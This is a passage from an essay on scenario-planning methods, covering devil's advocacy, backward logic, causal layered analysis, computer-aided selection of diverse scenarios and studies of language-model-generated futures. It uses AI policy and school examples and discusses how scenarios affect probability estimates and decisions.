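Most of Kaltheuner's essay is devil's advocacy. She grants the scenario's premises and attacks its recommendations, and then she attacks the premises. A dialectical session would need a second team to assume that models become interchangeable and that American guarantees are worthless, write Europe's plan for that world with costs and dates, and defend it. Kaltheuner only sketches such a plan, suggesting that Europe could put the same wartime effort into reducing its dependence on American cloud companies.

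Dialectical inquiry seems more useful than devil's advocacy for producing scenarios, because it gives the team a second scenario, while devil's advocacy mostly weakens the first. But it takes longer, and the second sub-group may write a weak plan if it doesn't believe the assumptions behind it.

In a 1989 experiment that Wright and colleagues summarise, Schweiger and colleagues compared both techniques with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. In a questionnaire, participants rated both techniques above consensus for the quality of the outcome and for how well the group had questioned its assumptions. Wright and colleagues also report that both techniques leave group members with a good understanding of the reasoning behind the final decision.

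These are opinions about a process, and people who have just spent an afternoon arguing may well feel that they have been thorough. Wright and Goodwin criticize this research in general on the same grounds. They say it is quite extensive but has measured how much value people think the techniques add to a decision, not whether the forecasts behind the decision were any better. Ratings also can't show whether the arguing produces more varied scenarios.

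The techniques can also do harm. Wright and colleagues warn that badly managed conflict may leave a group less able to work together. An assigned critic can only challenge what they notice. Wright and colleagues recommend that sub-groups criticise one another's finished scenarios, but expect sub-groups from one organisation to have similar worldviews.

### Starting from an extreme outcome

Intuitive logics reasons forwards from present causes, which tends to produce unsurprising futures. Wright and Goodwin propose the reverse, which they call backward logic. They compare it to the fault trees that engineers use, where the analyst starts from the failure of a whole system and works down to the components that could have caused it. The procedure has five steps:

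1. The team names the organisation's main objectives and estimates the best and worst result it could get on each by the horizon year.
2. It lists the driving forces behind those results.
3. A facilitator makes the range wider and asks what could make the new extremes plausible, including forces that nobody has listed.
4. The team repeats this until it can no longer explain the extreme, and writes down why it considers anything beyond that point implausible.
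5. It works back from the widened range to find the forces, or combinations of forces, that account for most of it.

Suppose the education ministry mainly wants pupils to read well, and its team expects between 60% and 85% of them to reach the standard in 2036. The facilitator asks for a story in which only 40% do. Somebody suggests that AI tutors have become so good at reading aloud and summarising that pupils hardly ever read a page alone, and that schools notice late because the tests allow a tutor. When the facilitator lowers the figure to 20%, nobody can think of a cause short of war, and the team stops. The force behind the 40% story is how much pupils still read by themselves, which wasn't in any of the ministry's four clusters. In this story, better tutors make the result worse.

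The premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein made popular, applies the same shift to a plan. Before the work starts, the leader announces that the plan has failed badly, and each member writes down reasons alone before anyone speaks. In a premortem on the European plan, the leader might ask officials to imagine that it is 2031, the data centres are finished, and Europe is as dependent as ever. The officials might then write down what they had been willing to tell Kaltheuner only in private.

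Wright and Goodwin cite an experiment that supports the shift, in which people named more causes for an event when they imagined that it had already happened (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989). This technique helps with a known weakness of fault trees, people's tendency to forget causes they haven't been shown. But the experiment counted causes, and ten similar causes add less to a set of scenarios than two different ones. As Wright and Goodwin point out, people are also good at inventing explanations for events that have none, so a long list may make a team too confident in a story it made up.

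The choice of objectives also limits the method. A ministry that measures only reading scores will search for scenarios with extreme reading scores, but the herders of Epupa would have picked a different measure.

In *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method*, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) argue that intuitive logics concentrates on what Aristotle called efficient causes, earlier events that set off later ones. They have teams also look for his three other kinds. In *Europe 2031*, the ransomware wave that leads to the ban on open models is an efficient cause. A material cause lies in what a thing is made of, which can change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. AI's shift away from reasoning in readable language is roughly of this sort. Formal causes are rules and structures, such as the qualified majority that EU members fail to reach when they try to retaliate against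 the rationing. Final causes are the aims of people with the power to act, such as Washington's wish to beat China.

The story already has causes of all four kinds, but going through them actor by actor reveals gaps. American cloud companies dominate the European market, and in 2029 they halve supply to most of their customers because their government orders it. They might accept this, since in a shortage they can sell the capacity at home. Or they might sue, lobby, or move their newest equipment abroad before the rule takes effect, any of which would change the story.

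According to Wright and colleagues, Derbyshire and Wright later added that several chains of causes can lead to the same future. Signposts based on only one of those chains may therefore give no warning of the others. For example, a government watching for rationing and a ban on open models would not see the locked-in customer scenario coming, because there Europe ends up just as dependent with full access and no ban.

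### Causal layered analysis

The techniques so far are ways to question what will happen and why. The futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah also questions the language and beliefs that make some futures seem natural. Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* summarises his general approach, which uses six questions about any future, including what its hidden assumptions are and which future the person answering fears. Causal layered analysis is Inayatullah's main tool for "deepening", one of his six stages of futures work.

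The analysis examines an issue or scenario at four levels. The first, the litany, is the surface of headlines and numbers. Below it are the social and economic causes that policy reports discuss. The third level is the worldview that makes those causes seem like the relevant ones, and the fourth is the myth or metaphor that gives the story its emotional force. The group then changes one of the lower levels and works back up to see what different events would follow.

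Applied to *Europe 2031*, it might look like this. The right-hand column replaces the metaphor of a race with that of a road network:

| Level | In *Europe 2031* | With a different metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | Europe controls 5% of the world's AI computing power against America's 80% | One rural district in three has no AI service that its clinic can use |
| Causes | Late investment, slow procedures, few chips | Who pays for access, and who sets the technical standards |
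| Worldview | Countries need leverage to survive among rivals | Public bodies provide what everyone needs and decide where it goes |
| Metaphor | A race, with Europe falling behind | Roads, which someone plans and everybody uses |

The right-hand column leads to a scenario that none of the five reversals produced. In the 2030s, governments fund AI as they fund roads. They argue about which places get service and what users are charged, and rarely about the number of gigawatts. Members of parliament lose their seats when a service never reaches their district.

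Kaltheuner also works at these lower levels when she writes that the scenario treats the market as a force of nature to which Europe can only submit. Juijn and colleagues compare European AI policy to the early days of Covid, when an exponential curve was already under way and leaders had not yet noticed. Kaltheuner replies that officials in the pandemic could draw on virology and public health, while the claims about AI are hypotheses about technology, economics and geopolitics. The comparison also implies that the curve will continue unless somebody stops it, an assumption that a list of technical premises could easily omit.

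Causal layered analysis depends heavily on the person doing it. One analyst might identify the underlying metaphor of *Europe 2031* as a race, and another as a fall from greatness or a siege, and the method provides no way to decide which is right. Analysts can also use it unfairly by treating an opponent's beliefs as myth and their own as fact. *Europe 2031* draws its urgency from a metaphor, but that doesn't make it false, just as the "road" metaphor doesn't make the alternative true.

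Crawford considers Inayatullah's causal layered analysis strong for framing perspectives, but there seem to be no experiments on it like those on devil's advocacy. A team can still check its own results by asking whether the new scenario has different causes from the old one or only a different tone.

### Whether insiders can do it themselves

Dewar and colleagues say that insiders have to help find a plan's unstated assumptions, because this requires detailed knowledge of the plan and the organisation. They think it is "almost better" to have outsiders work out what could break the assumptions. Dewar also suggests that insiders give an outsider their list and say that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. People like to add what seems obvious to them, and he says that some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way.

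Juijn and colleagues argue for listening to another kind of insider, the members of a dense network in Silicon Valley. They think the clearest signals about AI come from this network, and that its members, despite their financial interests, have predicted AI far better than European sceptics. This is a reasonable point about what AI systems can do, but only the second assumption in the table is mainly about that. The others concern customers, courts, prices and two governments.

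The group's feedback came largely from its own circles. The people it thanks include members of the AI Futures Project and researchers in AI policy and forecasting. They could correct details, and those with institutional knowledge of the EU made the story more realistic, but the contradiction between the rationing rule and the security guarantee remained. Finding it required only a reader with no stake in the plan, not technical knowledge.

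But outsiders bring their own frames too. Kaltheuner's three alternative futures are a market crash, interchangeable models and open models that stay good enough. All three are about who earns money from AI, as one would expect from a critic interested in the political economy of technology. An expert on electricity grids or a trade unionist would probably have chosen others. Scenario practitioners try to address this by inviting "remarkable people", their term for people with unusual and contradictory views. Wright and Goodwin think such guests probably help, but note that the practice is unstructured and that nobody has evaluated it.

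Meissner and colleagues (2017) offer a more systematic method, according to Wright and colleagues. People inside an organisation and knowledgeable outsiders list the factors that could affect its future, and both groups rate each factor for impact and uncertainty. If insiders rate a factor significantly lower than outsiders do on both, the organisation has a blind spot. A factor counts as a weak signal if few people mention it at first but most later rate it as important and uncertain.

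The education ministry's officials thought the quality of AI tutors was important but predictable, while engineers might well have found it uncertain. Under the rule, a disagreement about uncertainty alone doesn't count as a blind spot, so a scenario team would do well to look at such cases too. The ratings can't show who is right. Outsiders may find a factor uncertain because they know less about it, so the team still has to ask them for their reasons.

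## Generating and selecting a varied set by computer

A team that has found its blind spots still has to choose which scenarios to write. Teams usually pick two uncertainties with two outcomes each and write a story for each of the four combinations. Wright and Goodwin object that this "may restrict the diversity" of the scenarios, because every other uncertainty only fills in details. If public refusal to use AI isn't one of the two, it may get a paragraph in one story, or none at all, even if one member thinks everything depends on it.

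Scenarios built on two axes are easy to draw and remember, but a computer can handle ten. It can list every combination of many factors and pick out a few that differ widely. Since about 2023, language models have also been able to write a story for each scenario.

### Combining factors

Morphological analysis, the Centre for Future Generations' method of combining factors and discarding inconsistent combinations, keeps more factors in play than a grid. The Centre's factors had two states each, but a factor can have more, as in this small example for AI in 2036:

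| Factor | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Steady | Much faster | Levels off |
| Who controls the systems | A few companies | National governments | Anyone, on cheap hardware |
| Public response | Welcome | Grudging use | Organised refusal |
| Relations between states | Cooperation | Competition | Open hostility |

Four factors with three states each give 81 combinations. Four digits, one per factor, describe each combination, so 0112 means steady progress, government control, grudging use and open hostility.

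The team can find the inconsistent combinations without reading all 81 by checking whether each pair of states could exist together, which takes 54 judgements here. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs.

Suppose the team decides that if progress were much faster, not everyone could run the strongest systems, because they would need data centres that few can afford. It also decides that states couldn't cooperate on AI if anyone could run the systems, because no government could enforce an agreement. Each rule removes nine combinations, but three combinations break both, so 15 go and 66 remain.

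A single mistaken rule can remove many futures. The Centre for Future Generations excluded every combination in which the United States and China race to develop AI but AI does not automate AI research. This rule covers a quarter of its 512 combinations. The Centre reasoned that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the gains from automated research. That may be right, but governments could also race out of fear or for prestige.

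Wright and Goodwin describe how hard it can be to decide what is plausible. At a British defence company where one of them runs scenario exercises, participants sometimes propose a meteor strike or an alien invasion. The team can't trace such events back to causes in the present, so they don't fit into a causal story. Wright and Goodwin recommend keeping a separate list of shocks, which a team could build by brainstorming, asking specialists, or having some members play an adversary who wants to do as much damage as possible.

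### Choosing scenarios that are far apart

Sixty-six scenarios are too many to plan with, so a team keeps only a few. In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) write that most authors agree these few should be internally consistent and different enough from each other to cover a diverse set of futures.

Teams that choose scenarios by hand often miss the second goal. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) describe two common faults. In a conservative set, every scenario stays close to business as usual, while an unbalanced set arbitrarily mixes conservative and extreme scenarios. They propose generating sets that are, in a mathematical sense, as diverse as possible, and they found that a set of storylines from climate research was less diverse than it could have been.

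In a simple version of the idea, the computer measures how different two scenarios are by counting the factors on which they differ. It finds the two most similar scenarios in every group of four, then picks a group whose most similar pair differs on the most factors. The 66 combinations form 720,720 groups of four, which a laptop can check quickly.

A two-by-two grid does badly on this test. Suppose the team crosses pace with control and leaves the other two factors at grudging use and competition, which it thinks is how things stand today. Its scenarios are 0011, 0111, 1011 and 1111, and four of the six pairs differ in only one factor. In the following set, every pair differs in three:

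- 0000 (steady progress, a few companies, a welcoming public, cooperation). Governments agree on common safety rules for AI, as they have for airlines, and people trust the companies that follow them.
- 0112 (steady progress, government control, grudging use, open hostility). After a long blackout that each side blames on the other's AI, governments take over their own AI industries. People use the state's system because they can't file a tax return without it.
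- 1011 (much faster progress, a few companies, grudging use, competition). Countries cut taxes to attract data centres. Workers dislike the new systems, but their employers insist on them.
- 1120 (much faster progress, government control, organised refusal, cooperation). Frightened by the speed of change, governments negotiate a treaty in secret and run the strongest systems jointly. When the public finds out, strikes shut down ports and hospitals.

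No four scenarios can do better on this test. Each factor has only three states, so for each factor, at least two of the four scenarios must share a state. At least one pair will therefore differ in three factors or fewer.

The average difference between pairs, used as a rough measure for the ministry's school scenarios, can be high even when two scenarios are nearly identical. The set 0000, 0001, 1112 and 2222 averages 3.3, compared with 3 for the set above, but 0000 and 0001 differ only in whether states cooperate or compete. A team that chose by the average might therefore write nearly the same story twice.

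The closest-pair rule also can't always separate a set that covers every state in the table from one that doesn't. The four scenarios described above never include a levelling-off of progress or systems that anyone can run. The set 0000, 0111, 1021 and 2202 uses every state, and two of its pairs differ in all four factors. The rule scores both sets the same because the closest pair in each differs in three factors. A team therefore needs a second test for ties, such as whether the set uses every state. Here that test would favour the second set, which includes 2202, a future where progress stalls and good models spread to every laptop. People are delighted with them, and hostile governments use the same models for attacks that nobody can trace.

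### Whose idea of a difference

The rule counts every difference equally, but the people who will use the scenarios might not. Suppose they think competition and open hostility are only half as different as competition and cooperation. The closest pair in the set 0000, 0112, 1011 and 1120 then scores 2.5 instead of 3. The closest pair in the set 0000, 0111, 1021 and 2202 still scores 3, so this second set is the safer choice if nobody is sure how to weigh the difference.

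Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, developed a method that searches for small, maximally diverse sets of scenarios. It allows for uncertainty about how the team framed the factors and states, and about which combinations stakeholders would consider diverse. They built it into a software tool, which the agricultural research network CGIAR and its partners used for scenarios about food security, livelihoods and regional environmental change.

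Teams also have to decide how many scenarios to write. Carlsen and Talebian found that existing scenario sets from climate research were fairly diverse, but they raised the question of a trade-off between covering more futures and adding redundant scenarios. In the example with four factors, redundancy sets in after nine scenarios. If any two scenarios must differ in at least three factors, no two can match in both pace and control, and there are only nine combinations of those. A tenth scenario would match one of the others in both, so the two would differ in at most two factors.

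Some simulation models can calculate thousands of futures, for instance for an energy system. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to find diverse, plausible and comprehensive scenarios of complex systems such as cities. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) selects from simulated futures by combining a search for those in which a proposed policy does badly with a search for a diverse range.

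The education ministry could do something similar by hand. It would first mark the combinations in which its ten-year contract with a tutoring company goes wrong, then keep a few with very different causes, such as a court ruling, a price rise and a shortage of teachers. But this ties the scenarios to plans somebody has already proposed, so it may miss a future that calls for a completely different plan.

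### Who chooses the factors

Whichever rule a team uses, the computer can only work with the factors the team gives it. The 81 combinations cover pace, control, public response and relations between states. They don't include whether young people still ask older neighbours for advice, which was the worry from Ocean View, so the computer treats two scenarios that differ only in this respect as the same.

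Adding a factor takes little work. A fifth factor with three states, such as whom people turn to for advice, raises the number of combinations to 243 but requires only 36 more consistency judgements. Knowing that the factor belongs on the list is harder, and the team can learn this from claimants, villagers or the people who write stories in surveys. The choice of states matters as well. A team that offers only "welcome", "grudging use" and "organised refusal" cannot record the answer from Epupa, where people wanted the rain machine and refused the herding drone.

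A combination chosen by computer also describes only a situation in 2036, so someone still has to work out what caused it before it becomes a scenario. Two teams could write quite different stories for 1120, depending on whether the strikes cause the treaty or the treaty causes the strikes. A single code can't describe a decade in which progress speeds up until 2030 and then stalls, unless the team makes that sequence one of the states.

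### Simulated agents and the Futures Wheel

Language models can write a causal story in seconds and suggest consequences that nobody on the team has listed. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) tested them on suggesting consequences, using a method called the Futures Wheel. A group writes a development in the middle of a sheet, asks what would happen next, and writes the answers in a ring around it. The group then asks the same question about each answer, and usually stops after three rounds.

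They applied the method to four uses of AI, from the established to the hypothetical:

- a chatbot companion
- a soft toy that answers children's science questions
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- an app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying

For each use, six simulated agents filled in a wheel. Every agent was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, with an assigned attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The agents couldn't see one another's answers. In the last round, the team prompted the agents for consequences with a significant effect on society or international markets. The model then sorted the consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The team repeated the procedure 30 times for each use.

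For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople recruited online filled in wheels on their own. Some of them could ask an AI for suggestions. These are the numbers of distinct risks for each use, with the agents' figures averaged over their runs:

| Who filled in the wheels | Distinct risks per use |
|---|---|
| Six simulated agents | 27 to 47 |
| Experts without AI | 7 to 17 |
| Laypeople without AI | 14 to 20 |
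| Experts who could ask an AI | 23 to 32 |
| Laypeople who could ask an AI | 13 to 23 |

Although 24 experts worked without AI, there were an average of only six per use, the same as the number of agents, so the comparison is fairer than it looks.

Fröhling and colleagues then had 290 other experts rate the risks without knowing where they came from. One group of 170 rated the agents' risks and judged 93% of them systemic, meaning they could spread widely through society. Seven specialists in relevant fields put the share at about 75%. Another 120 experts rated the risks that people had written and judged far fewer of them systemic, in one case only 12%. The human-written risks received higher ratings for likelihood and severity than the agents' risks, but lower ratings for novelty.

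The high share of systemic risks partly reflects the instructions. The prompt asked the agents for systemic consequences and defined the term, and the raters also received a definition, so the rating mostly measures whether the model followed the instructions.

The number of distinct risks also seems inflated. In one run that the team examined closely, removing duplicates only cut the list from 27 to 25. The published list for the chatbot companion has 21 entries. In three of them, the harm is a burden on healthcare, caused by declining mental health, by mental health emergencies, and by deteriorating physical and mental health. A scenario team would treat these as one outcome. Most entries also leave out how the chatbot causes the harm, so they do little to distinguish one scenario from another.

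The seven leaders made similar complaints. They set some risks aside because the risks applied to any AI, could hardly have been caused by the technology, or were worded too vaguely. One leader said that "changes in family values" could mean almost anything. They still found the lists broad, and several liked not having to start with a blank page.

The leaders added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One leader asked what happens if a child tells the toy that someone is hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Others suggested that children will grieve when a company discontinues a toy they love, and that griefbots could take over arranging funerals from families and religious communities. Each could start a scenario, because it includes a person, an event and a question about who acts next. But the leaders thought of these risks after reading the agents' lists,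 so the study can't show what they would have produced on their own.

### What a model leaves out

Repeating a prompt soon stops producing anything new. In the Futures Wheel study, the number of distinct risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs. The mix of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal risks hardly changed between runs (average similarity above 0.95). None of the final risks was environmental, although a leader pointed out that millions of discarded toys would add to electronic waste.

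Changing the model didn't solve this. GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, and Meta's Llama 3.3 produced about the same number, but all three almost entirely omitted environmental effects. The 119 Europeans who wrote stories about AI and the news didn't mention the environment either, so people can have the same gap. But a team can invite an energy engineer next time, while running the same prompt again will probably produce the same omission.

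The agents' one-word attitudes changed the results. In an early trial without them, more than 90% of the consequences in the last round were risks. With them, pessimistic agents still produced mostly risks, but optimistic ones contributed more benefits. However, an alarmed account and an enthusiastic account of the same toy may describe the same events, so this method may vary tone more than causes. Fröhling and colleagues suggest giving future agents professions and life experiences, such as a caregiver's. This might help, but a model playing a caregiver can draw only on what people have already written about caregiving.

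GPT-4 similarly favoured common themes when it wrote full stories. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, started from the fifty impacts that Kieslich's team had found in the Europeans' stories. At first they gave the model only the ten broad themes and asked for ten stories on each. Nine of the ten stories on well-being described mental harm and none described physical harm. Only two of the ten on education were really about education.

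They then named each of the 50 impacts in the prompt and asked for three stories about each, set in the United States in 2029. Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the impact requested, and they could use only 39 of the 50 impacts. When the prompt asked for physical harm, GPT-4 wrote about anxiety and paranoia. Requests for abstract impacts, such as a lack of accountability in the media, tended to produce stories about fake news. The model never produced a usable story about discrimination, which the team thinks may be due to the filters that keep it from writing offensive text.

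The study's main purpose was to test the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which among other things require labels on some AI-made content. GPT-4 rewrote every story as if these rules were in force, and 234 Americans then rated both versions, with six people rating each of the 117 pairs. The average severity fell from 3.66 to 3.28 on a five-point scale, and the raters considered the stories quite plausible.

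These ratings depend on what GPT-4 assumed about labels. In one of its original stories, a made-up scandal drives a politician out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries a label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. The raters found this less severe, but some of the Europeans had expected readers to ignore such labels. GPT-4 apparently rarely wrote that future. A policymaker who relied on the ratings might therefore conclude that labels work, when GPT-4 had only assumed that they do. A scenario team could ask for two rewritten versions, one in which people comply with the law and notice the labels and another in which they don't.

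### Are model-written ideas more alike?

In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another, because the model gave people similar ideas. Fröhling and colleagues adapted the experiment's novelty criteria for their ratings. In a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Sourati and colleagues argue that widespread use of language models could make human expression and thought more uniform in general.

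The policy study allows a rough comparison between people and GPT-4 as writers of AI scenarios. Its list of fifty impacts came from the 119 stories written by people, so those stories contain all fifty. GPT-4 wrote 100 stories, ten for each theme, and they missed at least one listed impact in nine of the ten themes. This suggests that the model covered a narrower range of impacts than a similar number of people. But the comparison favours the people, because the list excludes any impact that appeared only in GPT-4's stories. The people also had different jobs and lived in different countries, while one model wrote all 100 stories from nearly the same prompt.

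The Futures Wheel study suggests the opposite. Of the risks people listed, 86% were social for the chatbot companion and 89% for the griefbot, and none were political or economic. The agents' risks were between 42% and 78% social, depending on the use, so the model covered more categories than small groups of people did. Both results could hold if a model quickly reaches the breadth of a handful of people and then stops, while a larger and more mixed group continues to add ideas. Neither study tested this directly. A better test would give the same brief to a hundred varied people and a hundred runs of several current models, sort the stories by cause without knowing who wrote them, and compare how much the stories in each group differ.

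### Writing up a chosen combination

The policy study also showed that GPT-4 covered more when the prompt named a specific impact than when it named a broad theme. A team that has already chosen its combinations can therefore reduce the model's tendency towards common themes by giving it one combination at a time.

Persson, Amann and colleagues did roughly this in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, for a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, that wanted scenarios about recycling. An earlier workshop with its managers had produced seven themes, such as product design, energy and responsibility for waste, each with two or three possible directions, which makes 288 combinations. Ten managers split into two groups, and each group picked one direction for every theme and titled its scenario. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts, and ChatGPT wrote drafts while the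 managers listened to a presentation. Facilitators and managers then revised the drafts together.

The two drafts, "EU's most sustainable circular city" and "Tough match", were similar in style, which Persson and colleagues attribute to the similar choices behind them. The groups had chosen the same direction for four of the seven themes, and both assumed complex products, more reuse, digital tracking and as much recycling as possible. They differed on how people sort waste, who manages it and what happens to energy prices. One prompt also mentioned a growing regional supply of materials, and the other a growing global supply and more demand for secondary materials, which were cheaper than new ones. A distance rule would have shown the overlap before the drafts were written, and the facilitator could have asked one group to choose again.

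The managers were new to scenario work and mostly liked the process. Six of the ten answered a survey afterwards and tended to agree that creating a scenario gave them a sense of ownership and that ChatGPT added value. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the survey whether they would have felt the same about a scenario written by a person. ChatGPT was perhaps most useful when some managers thought that one or more trends it had described as good news were bad, which started a discussion.

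Persson and colleagues recommend using a model as a "co-pilot", not an autopilot. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, likewise argues that AI should complement policymakers' judgement, not replace it. This is hard to practise when the draft reads well, because a fluent story can depart from its brief unnoticed. A scenario team can adapt the check from the policy study by asking someone who hasn't seen the code to read each draft and write down which state of each factor it describes. If a story meant to be 1120 comes back as 1111, the model has turned organised refusal into grudging use and cooperation into competition, and the writers know to restore those two factors.

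## Whether more varied scenarios improve judgement and decisions

Choosing very different scenarios does not necessarily improve judgement or decisions. A varied set could cover more of what might happen, change how people think about an issue, lead them to better decisions, or improve their estimates of how likely things are. The same exercise can help with one of these and harm another. For example, a vivid story about a court case may persuade the ministry to prepare for one but also make it greatly overestimate how likely that is.

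Wright, Bradfield and Cairns (2013), in *Does the intuitive logics method*, reviewed what organisations want from scenario work and found three aims: understanding how events cause one another, challenging conventional thinking, and improving decisions. In their view, scenario methods address the first two, but among the recent additions to intuitive logics, only a scoring technique called multi-attribute value analysis directly addresses the third. They therefore consider "scenario planning" a misnomer. Their list doesn't include accurate probabilities, but people who have read a scenario usually form a view of how likely it is, even unasked.

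### Why a detailed story seems likely

Under the simulation heuristic, an event seems more likely the more easily people can imagine a sequence that leads to it. An official asked whether parliament will ban machine marking by 2036 may think of no particular reason why it would and say 10%. If she then hears the Tutors at home story, which runs from the marking failure to the lawsuit and the ban, she may give the whole story 25% because each step seems to follow from the one before.

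A story in which a serious marking failure leads to a successful lawsuit, and then to parliament banning machine marking, can't be likelier than the ban itself, because every future in which the story happens includes the ban. If a serious marking failure has a 30% chance, a successful lawsuit after such a failure 50%, and a ban after such a lawsuit 50%, the whole story has a chance of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

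Professional forecasters make the same mistake. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test at a 1982 forecasting congress. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47%.

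Wright and Goodwin report a further problem, which Healey and Hodgkinson raised in 2008. If participants build a scenario out of beliefs they already hold, imagining it in detail strengthens those beliefs. Engineers who spend three days writing an account of ever faster AI research may go home more confident that this will happen, although they have learned nothing new. Citing a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, Wright and Goodwin add that building scenarios can by itself make people overconfident in their ability to anticipate the future.

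Using several stories with different causes may counter this, but it causes trouble of its own.

### When the probabilities add up to too much

Tetlock, who collected the 28,000 expert predictions, also tested how scenario exercises affect experts' probability estimates. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists estimated the probabilities of possible futures for Canada and Japan, such as Quebec breaking away. They then worked through more detailed scenarios branching from those futures, and raised their estimates for so many of the branches that the total passed 100%, although only one of the futures could happen.

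The effect was stronger in the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate contradictions, than in those he calls hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes had been the better forecasters in his main study. Their openness seems to have made them take each new story seriously, while the hedgehogs mostly held on to the future they already expected. Scenario exercises may therefore do the most damage to the estimates of open-minded people.

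Invented figures for the ministry's four school scenarios show what can happen. Suppose its officials estimate the chance of each before the workshop and again after they have written all four stories:

| Scenario | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription schools | 70% | 70% | 47% |
| Tutors at home | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| One national tutor | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| The reading room | 10% | 20% | 13% |
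| Total | 100% | 150% | 100% |

Scaling the figures back to 100% makes them consistent, but the favourite has dropped from 70% to 47% without anyone learning anything new about schools. The figures alone aren't enough to tell whether this is an improvement. The new ones may be closer to the truth if the officials were overconfident, as experts often are, but if 70% was a sound estimate, the workshop has made it worse.

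A team can reduce the risk that vivid scenarios distort its forecasts by asking people for probabilities before and after they develop the scenarios, and having them divide exactly 100 points among the outcomes each time. It can then ask anyone whose estimate has changed to explain why. Realising that they had overlooked something, such as a possible lawsuit, is a good reason to revise a forecast, but finding an outcome easier to imagine is not.

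### Whether participants think differently

The evidence is more favourable on changing people's minds. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, an official may welcome a plan that keeps 200 of 600 rural schools open but reject the same plan when it is described as closing 400 of them. People tend to take bigger risks when they hear the description that mentions closures. Someone who has already pictured several outcomes from several sides may depend less on the wording.

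The experiment compared ways of planning, so it doesn't show whether a varied set of scenarios works better than a narrow one. It also didn't run for the ten years needed to see how the decisions turned out, but it did measure more than participants' opinions of the exercise.

Others have tried to judge the scenarios themselves. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, note that little research exists on how to ensure that a scenario is good. They drew up criteria for crisis management scenarios, including creativity, and checked with scholars and practitioners whether different raters gave similar ratings. Such agreement helps in comparing sets of scenarios, but raters from one profession could all approve a scenario that misses what matters.

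Managers who change their minds during a scenario exercise may revert to their old views when they return to work. Wright and Goodwin describe a study of a British clothing retailer whose managers, after years of success, played down signs that their strategy was failing. The firm made small adjustments while its market changed faster. Wack's team had much the same problem at Shell.

### Whether decisions improve

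A varied set can improve a decision by changing which plan looks best. Wright and Goodwin propose setting each option against each scenario and looking at its flexibility, diversity and insurability. The education ministry could do a simple version. Suppose it is choosing between a ten-year contract with one tutoring company and a dearer two-year contract that lets it switch. It scores each from 0 to 100 in every scenario, taking cost and pupils' results into account:

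| Plan | Subscription schools | Tutors at home | One national tutor | The reading room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year contract | 90 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Two-year contract | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

The ten-year contract would have looked better in every scenario of the set that varied only the date, but here it scores higher in one scenario out of four. A cautious minister might now choose the two-year contract because its worst score is 50, compared with 10 for the ten-year contract.

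A minister who prefers to weigh the scenarios by their likelihood needs probabilities. With the estimates from before the workshop, the ten-year contract scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 69, and the two-year contract scores 58. With the scaled estimates from after it, the ten-year contract falls to about 53 and the two-year contract to about 57. The ministry would switch to the two-year contract because its officials had spent a day imagining scenarios. The switch is an improvement only if the first estimates were overconfident, so the benefit to the decision depends partly on whether the exercise made the estimates more or less accurate.

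The cautious minister avoids this problem, but under her rule anyone can make a plan look bad by adding a scenario in which it fails, however unlikely that scenario is. A team that sets out to produce extreme scenarios should therefore not give them to someone who judges plans only by their worst case.

### How long the effects last

The best count of lasting effects outside the laboratory comes from 23 participatory projects that ran between 2003 and 2014. Cairns and Wright report that Oteros-Rozas and colleagues went back to these projects and found evidence in only two that effects lasted more than a year after the project ended.

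Two out of 23 is a poor result, but it may understate the projects' lasting effects. Oteros-Rozas and colleagues published their findings in 2015, when the most recent projects had had barely a year to show such effects. Some communities may also have changed their plans without anyone recording that a workshop was the reason. Still, anyone who promises lasting change from a participatory exercise has little evidence for it.

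Newer projects haven't settled the matter. Cairns and Wright describe work by Bourgeois and colleagues with farming communities in India, Indonesia and the Philippines. The participants acted on their scenarios, but Bourgeois and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether the local organisations had become important in shaping change.

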